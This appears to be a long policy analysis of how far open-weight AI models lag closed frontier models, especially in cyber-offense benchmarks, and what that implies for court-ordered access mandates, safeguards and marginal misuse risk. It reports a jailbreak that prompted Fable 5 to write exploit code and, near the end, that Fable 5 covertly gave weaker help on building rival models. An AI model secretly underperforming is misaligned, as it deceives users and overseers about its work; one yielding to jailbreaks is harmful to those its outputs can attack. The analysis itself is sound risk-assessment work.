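Epoch AI's cybersecurity index offers a simple example. It combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can construct an exploit, meaning a working attack on a software flaw. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores for October 2026. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 160, which put it between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (157, released 5 March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released 23 April). Epoch AI published the finding on 16 October, a little over seven months after GPT-5.4's release and a little under six months after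 GPT-5.5's. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports the lag as 6 to 7 months. The best closed models scored 171, so the vertical gap was 11 points. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

### Epoch AI's averages

For general capability, Epoch AI reports averages over many days. In October 2025 it found that open-weight models had lagged by an average of three months, or about 7 points, since January 2023. In May 2026 it repeated the exercise for the first five months of that year and found a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

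For each day in the period, the researchers took the open-weight model with the highest score and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because every score is an estimate, they recalculated the index many times from resampled benchmark results. They considered the closed model not significantly better if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of those recalculations.

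This test favors open-weight models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 with an uncertainty range from 148 to 159, so it could count as level with a closed model several points above it. When the researchers required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag grew from four months to six.

The cybersecurity figure of 6 to 7 months compares best estimates directly, so its proper counterpart is the general figure of six months, not four. Using four months would greatly overstate how much further behind open-weight models are in hacking than in general.

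### Lags in cybersecurity and other skills

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests and compares the release dates of models that perform similarly. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months. It had been 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks in skills such as reverse engineering and cryptography, on which GLM-5.2, released by Z.ai in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. The 7-month figure comes from simulated company networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. On one of these, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

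AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks, and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. But if an assessor worries about attackers with little skill of their own, the network test is probably the relevant one, because the model has to do everything.

Other testers broadly agree. The Decoder reported in April 2026 that the firm Lyptus Research had found a lag of about 5.7 months in offensive cybersecurity. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in this field at its release, but found it significantly weaker than the strongest closed US models. GLM-5.3 then did better, completing 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese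 AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though it was still behind the leading models.

The lag also depends on whether the assessor compares scores or the dates when a particular ability first appeared. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Five months later, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with similar capabilities had arrived, and gave GLM-5.3 as the example. On Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 was still 5 points below Mythos Preview. Both findings can be right, because a model can gain an ability without matching the first model that had it.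 When a hazard depends on a model crossing a capability threshold, the date it crosses matters more than when its scores catch up.

None of these figures applies to biology. AISI warns that its results allow no inference about other capabilities, and lags vary by skill. For example, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. To get a lag for work with pathogens, an assessor needs dated scores for open-weight and closed models on the same biology tests, and can then count back as in the GLM-5.3 example. The tester should use versions of the closed models without their safeguards, because refusals count as failures and would make a closed model with strict safeguards look less capable than it is.

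### Public benchmarks flatter open-weight models

Developers can train on a public benchmark's questions, or on tasks made to resemble them, but they can't easily do so when the benchmark's owner keeps the questions private. A comparison of 17 benchmarks from spring 2026 found that open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public ones and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones.

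For each benchmark, the comparison used a series of scores, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between a closed model first reaching each score and an open-weight model doing so. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several of these scores in September 2024 and DeepSeek R1 passed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

The private figure may be somewhat too high. OpenAI had access to material from one of the private benchmarks, and testers had partly exposed the questions of another by sending them to closed models through the developers' servers. Testers also tend to run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. But Epoch AI acknowledges that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and that its own figure of four months may be too low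 as a result.

Experience with real work suggests a longer lag than public benchmarks do. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, open-weight models struggled even with well-defined ones such as coding and data analysis. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write that Kimi K3 may outscore Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the benchmarks they selected, but that they still prefer Fable 5 for daily work, partly because of the tools Anthropic has built around it.

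A single benchmark can mislead even more. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reported in August that GLM-5.3 had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a public test of finding software flaws, but had done worse than Western models on other security and coding tests. An assessor who looked only at CyberGym would have concluded that the closed models had no lead in cybersecurity. Mythos Preview had already scored close to the maximum on CyberGym, so the test could no longer distinguish the best models.

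Composite indexes reduce this problem but don't remove it. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that in late October, Moonshot AI's new model ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. That same week, Astra shared first place on the ECI. An assessor should check any lead on at least two indexes, preferably including one with private tests.

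### The newest estimate

The most recent figure for the lead is from 3 December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which keeps a common scale over time. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

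The lag had been only 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot AI published the weights. It grew by 29 days over the next 29 days because no better open-weight model appeared. The lag always grows by a day per day between major open releases and shrinks with each one, so an assessor who measures just after a release will get an unusually low figure. An average is safer for a mandate that will run for years, but the lag on the day of the transfer matters more for a one-time transfer of weights.

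Raschka also separates models by country. The best US open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind. For a company that can't or won't use a Chinese model, the closed models' lead over the best available open-weight model is therefore almost six months. An attacker is unlikely to care where a model comes from and can use Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is only three months behind. So the assumption that a downloadable model is a substitute up to its own capability level can hold for attackers but fail for some legitimate customers.

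| Source | Date or period | What it measured | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | General capability, average | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General capability, average | 4 months (6 under a stricter test) |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks | Spring 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks | Spring 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
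| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | General capability | 93 days |

### A lag is not the distance to the best model

Raschka's 93-day lag depends only on when a closed model first reached 337, so it would be the same if Fable 5.2 had scored 340 or 440. It therefore doesn't measure how long open-weight models will need to match Fable 5.2, which is what someone deciding whether to open up that model would most like to know.

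An assessor should report the gap in index points along with the lag, because an open-weight model can be only a few months behind one closed model and still be well behind the best one. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) illustrates this with GLM-5.2, which had 51 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in June 2026, 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 reached that level. Fable 5, the best closed model, already had 60, nine points more. By early December the lag was still about three months, and EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points. Artificial Analysis changes the index's tests between versions, so the two gaps may not be strictly comparable, but they show how the lag can hold steady while the gap in points stays the same or grows.

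Averages also hide sudden jumps in capability. Epoch AI estimated in June that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in cybersecurity, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. When a closed model makes such a jump, the points gap widens at once, but the lag doesn't change because the best open-weight model still matches the same older model. The lag grows only later, if open-weight models take unusually long to make the same jump. AISI says its lag estimate of 4 to 7 months can't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

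Cloutier and colleagues think such jumps are normal. They divide the history of language models into periods of early scaling, reasoning and agents, each of which began with a closed model moving well ahead of open ones. In the reasoning period, an updated DeepSeek R1 took 8.5 months to match o1-preview. In the current period, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. By their measure, the time to catch up has roughly halved with each period.

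That trend is not secure enough to project forward, because it relies on different benchmarks for each period and other measures point the other way. Epoch AI's average rose slightly between its two studies, and the comparison of 17 benchmarks found that the lag had been growing since DeepSeek R1 came out in January 2025. By yaroslavvb's count, the longest lag on record, 9.8 months, belongs to DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, only weeks before R1. A study that starts from V3 will therefore tend to show open-weight models catching up, while one that starts from R1 will tend to show them falling behind.

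### Unreleased models and distillation

All these estimates count from the date a closed model becomes available, although its developer has had it for longer. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. If Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, as they assume for the sake of argument, then 114 days passed before Anthropic released Fable 5. If Fable 5.1 had the same 114-day delay and Kimi K3.1 Pro had none, Raschka's 93 days would become 207, or almost seven months. Epoch AI likewise warns that its estimate may be too low because closed developers don't always release their most capable models.

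Whether to include unreleased models depends on what the mandate covers. If it applies only to models on a developer's price list, the release date is the right place to start. But on a broad reading, the Vanderbilt draft bill might cover models that only the developer's own engineers use, in which case the relevant lead is that of the best internal model. Outsiders can't measure that lead, so the assessor would have to ask the developer for the scores. Models available only to approved customers need a separate line. For example, Anthropic at first supplied Mythos Preview only to selected defenders of critical software, and a frontier that includes it is 3 points higher in April than one that stops at GPT-5.5.

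*Distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, may shorten the lag. Cloutier and colleagues mention it among the reasons no developer's advance stays exclusive for long. An assessor can't tell from benchmark scores how much of the catching up comes from distillation. But distillation requires access to the stronger model, so an order to sell Crest to more customers could help open-weight developers catch up with it, unless its developer detects and stops customers who collect outputs for training. The lead that an assessor measures before the order may therefore not last as long as past lags suggest.

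### The lead over open-weight models and the lead over closed rivals

All the figures so far measure the lead over open-weight models, which anyone can download. That lead matters for risk because people can use a downloaded model without being monitored. Market power depends on everything a customer could use instead, including other developers' closed models, so a developer can be far ahead of the best open-weight models and have no lead over its closest competitor.

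OpenAI and Anthropic were in this position in October 2026. In cybersecurity, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 171 on Epoch AI's index, 11 points above GLM-5.3, the top-scoring open-weight model. Scores for general capability were almost as close, with Astra and Opus 5.5 at 169, another OpenAI model at 168 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166. A customer that lost access to Astra could have bought an equally capable model from Anthropic the same day.

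To keep the two leads apart, let *L*(open) be a model's lead in points over the best open-weight model and *L*(rival) its lead over the best closed model that a different company sells. A customer cut off from the model can switch to whichever alternative is better, so its loss of capability is the smaller of the two leads:

loss = min(*L*(open), *L*(rival))

In the earlier example where a competitor's closed model scores one point below Crest, *L*(open) is 15 and *L*(rival) is 1. An assessor who used the 15 points as evidence of market power would overstate the customer's loss fifteenfold.

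The formula also shows that a model must be ahead of every open-weight model for its quality to give its developer market power, but that such a lead is not enough. Astra and Opus 5.5 were both far ahead of every open-weight model, but neither gave its developer an advantage over the other company. For models like these, a mandate could add to risk while giving customers little that they could not already buy elsewhere.

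*L*(rival) can change quickly. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on the ECI. The previous high was 169, scored by OpenAI's Astra, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. In one day Anthropic went from a tie with OpenAI to a 5-point lead, which is more than half the average gap between closed and open-weight models earlier in the year. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 also scored 169, but it doesn't count as an alternative because a company that refuses to sell one model to a competitor may refuse to sell the other.

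Even a nearly certain lead can be too small to matter to most customers. Bogaart and colleagues report a 99% probability that Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1, which scores only 3 points lower. They report a 72% probability that Astra is more capable than Opus 5.5, although the two have the same rounded score. Whether a 3-point lead matters depends on what customers use the model for, which the index doesn't measure.

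## Step 3: Establish what access the mandate would add

A model's capability lead creates marginal risk only when people who could not already use the model gain access to it. If Crest is on general sale, an order to serve one more start-up therefore adds little risk, even with Crest's 15-point lead. If the developer supplies Crest only to fifty approved companies, the lead is the same, but the order might give access to people who would otherwise have to use the open-weight model.

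The assessor therefore needs a separate baseline for each person the order would reach, including the customers of the start-up it benefits:

added capability = what the person can do after the order − the most the person could do before it

Suppose the developer sells Crest to the public with safeguards that let through only 10 of the 100 test attacks. An attacker would do better with the open-weight model, which can carry out 20. If the order gives a start-up the same safeguarded service, the attacker can still carry out 20, so the order adds no capability. If it gives someone Crest without safeguards, that person can carry out 55, a gain of 35. The harm then depends on how many people get that access and whether anyone can monitor them and cut them off.

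### Four kinds of order

| | Model on general sale | Model under restricted release |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Equal terms for one more customer of a service anyone can buy; adds little | A monitored service for a customer the developer has not approved; the added risk depends on the vetting |
| Weights | A copy that works without the developer's filters or monitoring; adds a lot, although the model is on sale | A copy of a model that few people could use at all; adds most |

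Most neutrality disputes, including the one over Windsurf, concern hosted access to a model on general sale, so the added risk is small, though it may not be zero. A start-up that resells the model through its own app may check its customers less carefully than the developer does. A larger quota also makes it easier to collect outputs for distillation. If the developer exempts some customers from its safeguards, a start-up could claim the same exemption as part of equal terms. An order granting that exemption would in effect open up a restricted model.

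For hosted access to a restricted model, how much access the order adds depends largely on whether it leaves the vetting in place. If the rival has to pass the same checks as existing users, the order adds one vetted organisation, which the developer can still monitor and cut off. If the order replaces those checks with a right to be served, it also helps an attacker who sets up a plausible company.

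The risk of handing over the weights of a model on general sale is easy to underestimate. The public can use such a model only with its safeguards, whereas a company that holds the weights can turn off the filters and train the model to stop refusing requests. A court would presumably order a transfer to a particular rival, not the public, so the main danger is that someone steals or leaks the rival's copy. Each additional holder gives thieves another target, and theft was already a concern in Washington in June 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026). Senator Jim Banks had asked officials how the US could protect weights from China and other adversaries.

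Handing over the weights of a restricted model gives recipients a model that hardly anyone could use before, and the developer can't monitor how they use it.

### April 2026: Mythos Preview goes to approved partners

Anthropic's Mythos models are the best real case for testing these distinctions, because access to them changed several times in 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plans to make the model generally available. *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains why. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and could often work out how to exploit them without human help. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old.

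Anthropic supplied the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Participants were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own and open-source software before attackers had anything comparable.

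Willison (2026) supported restricting access in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, acknowledges reasonable arguments for tiered access but asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse excluded applicants have. It also notes that some people saw the Mythos launch as a publicity stunt.

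A neutrality rule in force that April would have changed little for most rivals. A start-up making a coding tool could not have claimed to be "similarly situated" to a company that maintains an operating system, and no partner had received the model to build coding tools for sale. The list included Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic in AI, so Anthropic was not excluding companies just for being competitors. A security company that competes with CrowdStrike would have had a better claim. If it had met the same security requirements, admitting it would have added one defender to a group of about 50.

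A duty to supply any rival that asked would have been far more dangerous. In April no downloadable model could do what Mythos Preview did, and Anthropic did not yet have safeguards it trusted to block the worst uses. By September Anthropic's researchers were describing the open-weight GLM-5.3 as having similar capabilities, so such a duty could have given attackers a head start of up to five months. Software companies needed those months to fix the flaws the partners were finding.

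### June 2026: general sale, then a US ban

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries. Each partner first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. It also wrote that a general release would need very robust safeguards, which it had not yet built and, to its knowledge, no other developer had either.

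A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a version to the public. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes two products made from one underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards that passed some requests, such as those about hacking, to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

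A judge who had accepted on 2 June that no version was safe for general sale would have had to reconsider a week later, because from 9 June most rivals could buy Fable 5. An order to supply it would then have added almost no risk.

Three days later, on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter cited national security authorities without giving details, and that officials seemed worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting around the safeguards.

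Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic repeated the test on other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7.

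In effect, Anthropic argued that the jailbreak added no marginal risk. It had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and its tests covered only the technique in the Amazon report. The company says that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible, so a later jailbreak could expose more of what Mythos 5 can do. But officials had not published evidence that this one did.

A duty to supply rivals would have changed nothing during the ban unless it overrode export controls. A neutrality rule would also have changed nothing, because Anthropic had cut off all its customers equally. The directive still let US citizens on Anthropic's staff use the models, which would matter under a rule that covered a developer's internal use.

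On 26 June the US government allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). The Glasswing partners abroad had to wait. A European security company could then have shown that its American competitors had a model it could not get, which is a strong complaint under competition law. But an EU order to supply the model to that company would have required Anthropic to do what the US government still prohibited.

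The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models for testing before release. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the result a fragile truce.

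The underlying model stayed the same throughout these three weeks, but access to it changed. Before 9 June, about 200 organisations had, or were due to get, access to a model of this class. Anyone could then buy the safeguarded version, Fable 5, for three days. For the next two weeks, no customer could use either Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Some US institutions then got Mythos 5 before the public got Fable 5 back. An order to supply one rival would have added different access in each period, so the assessor has to fix a date for the baseline as well as for the capability lead.

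### July 2026: the government approves the customers

OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said officials had asked for the limited launch. On 8 July, the press reported that the administration had cleared a broad release. Citing CNBC, Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by mid-July the government was also deciding which companies could get restricted models from both developers. The partner lists for Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, now needed government approval. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

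The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* notes that the president's 2 June order expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing of AI models. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects that officials decide in near-total secrecy, without explicit authority from Congress, and could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own. In early August the administration reportedly completed a framework for such decisions and declined to publish it.

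Fried's *Who Governs the Machine?* quotes an official French advisory council that called the June suspension "the materialization of the kill switch", meaning Washington's power to turn off technology that Europe depends on. RUSI expects such episodes to push other countries towards open-weight models, many of them Chinese. If they do, restrictions meant to keep dangerous capabilities scarce could strengthen developers whose models nobody can monitor.

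Government approval limits what an access mandate can do. An order addressed to Anthropic can override only Anthropic's own refusal. If officials would also have rejected the customer, the order adds no access, risk or competition. A rival in that position would need a way to challenge the government's decision, which a statute could provide by requiring officials to publish their criteria and reasons. An assessor should therefore ask who turned the rival away, though this was often unclear to outsiders in the summer of 2026.

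### November 2026: would Fable be enough for rivals?

On 9 November Anthropic released a new pair, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) again describes as one underlying model. All users can buy Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2. Both cost $8 per million input tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words) and $40 per million output tokens.

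A court could order Anthropic to serve a rival and accept Fable as full compliance. That would probably give the legal start-up in the earlier examples nearly everything of value. When Fable 5 came out in June, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions never triggered the fallback to an older model, and that in those sessions Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that early tests of Fable 5.2 showed about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

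This weakens the argument that a mandate matters only where it is dangerous. Fable 5.2 is ahead of every open-weight model, so a rival denied access can't download an equivalent. Yet an order to supply it would add almost no risk, because anyone can already buy access and its safeguards block much of what an attacker would want. Assumption (4), that marginal risk is positive above the open-weight frontier, therefore doesn't hold for such an order. A mandate would be both useful and dangerous only for the work that the safeguards block.

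That is true only of hosted access. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the September versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, as two configurations of the same model. The classifiers that block dangerous requests are separate AI systems, which a company holding the weights could leave out. An order to hand over Fable's weights would therefore be close to an order to hand over Mythos, even if the judge meant only to share a product already on general sale.

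### Rivals that need what the safeguards block

The 95% figure is an average over all customers, and some rivals do nearly all their work in the other 5%. Fable 5.2 blocks exploit writing and penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. Opus 4.8 answers these requests instead, so a start-up that sells penetration tests would get the older model for the core of its product.

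Anthropic's own test shows how much a better model can matter for finding software flaws. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known flaws, against 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled. That is about 150 more flaws, and Opus 5.5 is itself much newer than the model Fable 5.2 falls back to.

Anthropic also competes in this market. Its product Claude Security scans customers' code for flaws and tracks whether they fix them. Business customers can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security without going through Anthropic's vetting programme, but a rival that wants to build a scanner on Mythos has to apply to the programme. This is a clearer example of a developer favouring its own product than the Windsurf case, because the rival can't get the same model just by paying for it.

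Anthropic could reply that a scanner which reports flaws and suggests repairs exposes less of the model than direct access does. That is fair, though a list of flaws in somebody else's code would also help an attacker. A neutrality rule could account for the difference by requiring Anthropic to admit rival scanners on the same published conditions, with a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal. The vetting system already exists, since Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers of access for qualifying security professionals since October. The remaining risk would come from vetting mistakes and criminals who break into an approved company's account.

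Life-science companies face a similar problem. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% but still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Biology blocks fell by about another 40% with Fable 5.2, which still stops most biology research tasks and passes them to Claude Opus 5. These limits affect ordinary commercial work, because drug developers routinely test whether compounds are poisonous. A small drug company without Mythos could fall behind a competitor that has it, and the small company would need much the same capability as someone trying to make a toxin.

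Companies that build competing AI models are the hardest case. Anthropic's terms of service prohibit using Claude to develop such models, and Fable 5 originally went further. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's technical documentation, which disclosed that Fable 5 would, without telling users, give less effective help with requests such as building systems to train large models. Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up other developers who might not have adequate safeguards, and estimated that the limits would affect 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company apologised after a day of protest and agreed to make the limits visible.

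Interconnects calls the limits market entrenchment presented as safety. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said they strengthened the argument that safety had been hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. The Next Web (2026) described them as an attempt to keep Chinese laboratories out and said the loudest complaints came from researchers on Anthropic's own side. Both motives could be real. A rival developer could use the model to make its own models more capable, and some developers publish their weights, so an order to lift the limits could advance the open-weight frontier. The order would then add risk through models that do not yet exist and that Anthropic could not monitor. An assessor would first need to check whether Fable 5.2 still has the limits, since Anthropic announced them for Fable 5.

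### Models used only inside the developer

In the months before a developer releases its newest model, its engineers can already use it to improve the company's products and train the next one. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted by Goldman, centred his criticism on this in June. He argued that Anthropic was letting itself use its top model for frontier research while promising to sabotage others who tried, and that this would increase the imbalance of power.

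A ban on favouring its own products could therefore restrict a developer most severely here. It would also add the most access of any hosted mandate, because no outsider can use the model now. If the neutrality draft covers internal use, outsiders would gain access to models whose dangerous capabilities the developer may not have finished testing.

Anthropic released Fable 5 nine weeks after it announced Mythos Preview. In the last month, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards, and it worked with the US and UK governments and private testers to attack those safeguards for thousands of hours in total. A rule that gave rivals the model as soon as Anthropic's engineers had it would have required access before that work was finished.

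Exempting all internal use would avoid this, but the developer could then keep its best model for its own products indefinitely and call the delay a safety measure. A narrower exemption could cover testing, research and work on safeguards, and end when the developer puts the model into a product it sells. Rivals could then get hosted access with the same safeguards, or apply for fewer safeguards on the same conditions as the developer's own business units. A developer that withheld a model for safety reasons would also have to keep it out of its own products, so using safety as a false excuse would cost it sales.

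Such a rule would still leave some of the advantage in place. Engineers who write a coding tool with the help of an unreleased model can make a better tool, even if the finished tool runs on a model that everyone can buy. Outsiders would struggle to detect this. A regulator could require the developer to record which teams use which models. Banning engineers from using unreleased models altogether would also prevent them from using the strongest available model to find security flaws in the developer's own software.

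## Step 4: Estimate the added risk for each hazard

Once the assessor knows who would gain access to which capabilities, the next job is to estimate the harm that could follow. Each hazard needs its own estimate, because a model can be a great help to a hacker and little help to someone trying to grow a pathogen. For any one hazard, the expected harm from a mandate is roughly

added harm = people who gain the capability × chance that each one tries to use it × rise in their chance of success × damage from a success

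Published tests mostly address how much access to a model raises an attacker's chance of success. Estimates of how many people want to cause harm are much less reliable. The damage from a successful attack can range from a stolen customer list to an epidemic, so a tiny rise in the chance of success can matter more in biology than a large one in hacking.

### The six steps and what they showed in 2024

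Kapoor and colleagues adapted their method from threat modelling, which computer security specialists use to work out how somebody might attack a system. It has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist already.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
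5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt to anything new.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

To assess a mandate, "without open models" becomes "without the order".

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. The studies on cyberattacks and biological weapons both lacked evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues noted that the earlier studies could still have been right, but those studies hadn't shown that open models made anything worse.

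They also applied the method to automated searches for software flaws. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low because attackers had used free tools for this for years, defenders could run the same searches first, and no criminal was known to have succeeded with an open model. On biology, they cited two studies in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding dangerous information, and added that information might not be the main obstacle.

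Kapoor and colleagues' low estimate for software flaws assumed that defenders would continue to have better access than attackers to the best tools. A developer that supplies its strongest model only to approved defenders helps preserve that advantage, which a badly designed mandate could remove.

The US telecommunications agency, NTIA, reached a similarly cautious position that July. Its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024), which drew on 332 public comments, found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be. NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence, track how long open models took to match closed ones, and be ready to act. It also warned that proof of a serious risk might arrive only after someone had developed or released the model.

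Since then, several organisations have started measuring the lag, and criminals have started using open models. The evidence on biology has improved less.

### Attackers and the version of the model they would get

Tse and colleagues sort potential attackers into four groups. Ordinary users rely on published jailbreaks and ready-made tools. Skilled developers can retrain a model with modest equipment. Professional teams can retrain it fully and build agents around it. A few well-resourced actors have staff and computing power comparable to an AI developer's. An assessor should account for links between these groups, because a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download.

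The form of the order therefore determines which version of the model to test. If the order requires hosted access, the assessor should test the service as the new customer would receive it and try to get around its safeguards. If it requires a transfer of weights, the assessor should test the most dangerous version that a capable team could make from them. For this reason, Tse and colleagues recommend that a developer treat a model as dangerous at a lower level of measured capability if it plans to publish the weights.

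The added risk also depends on how the developer made the model safe. Tse and colleagues report that researchers have undone the removal of hazardous knowledge from a trained model by training it further on as few as ten unrelated examples. Leaving hazardous material out of the training data is much harder to undo, although a user can still give the model such material later. If the developer of Crest filtered hazardous biology out of its training data, transferring the weights would probably add less biological risk than if the developer had only trained the model to refuse.

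### Cyberattack

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were pairing hacking frameworks built for security testers with cheap and capable open models or with closed models from illegal resellers. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that one framework, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

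For a mandate in late 2026, this belongs under existing risk, although in 2024 it would have counted as evidence that open models add to the risk. An attacker who already runs a framework on a capable open model gains from Crest only to the extent that Crest is better.

According to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses that attackers exploited were new, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency saw. This suggests that a criminal who attacks neglected systems doesn't need Crest. The 35 test attacks that Crest can carry out and the open-weight model can't are presumably the harder ones, and they would mostly threaten organisations that have kept up their defences.

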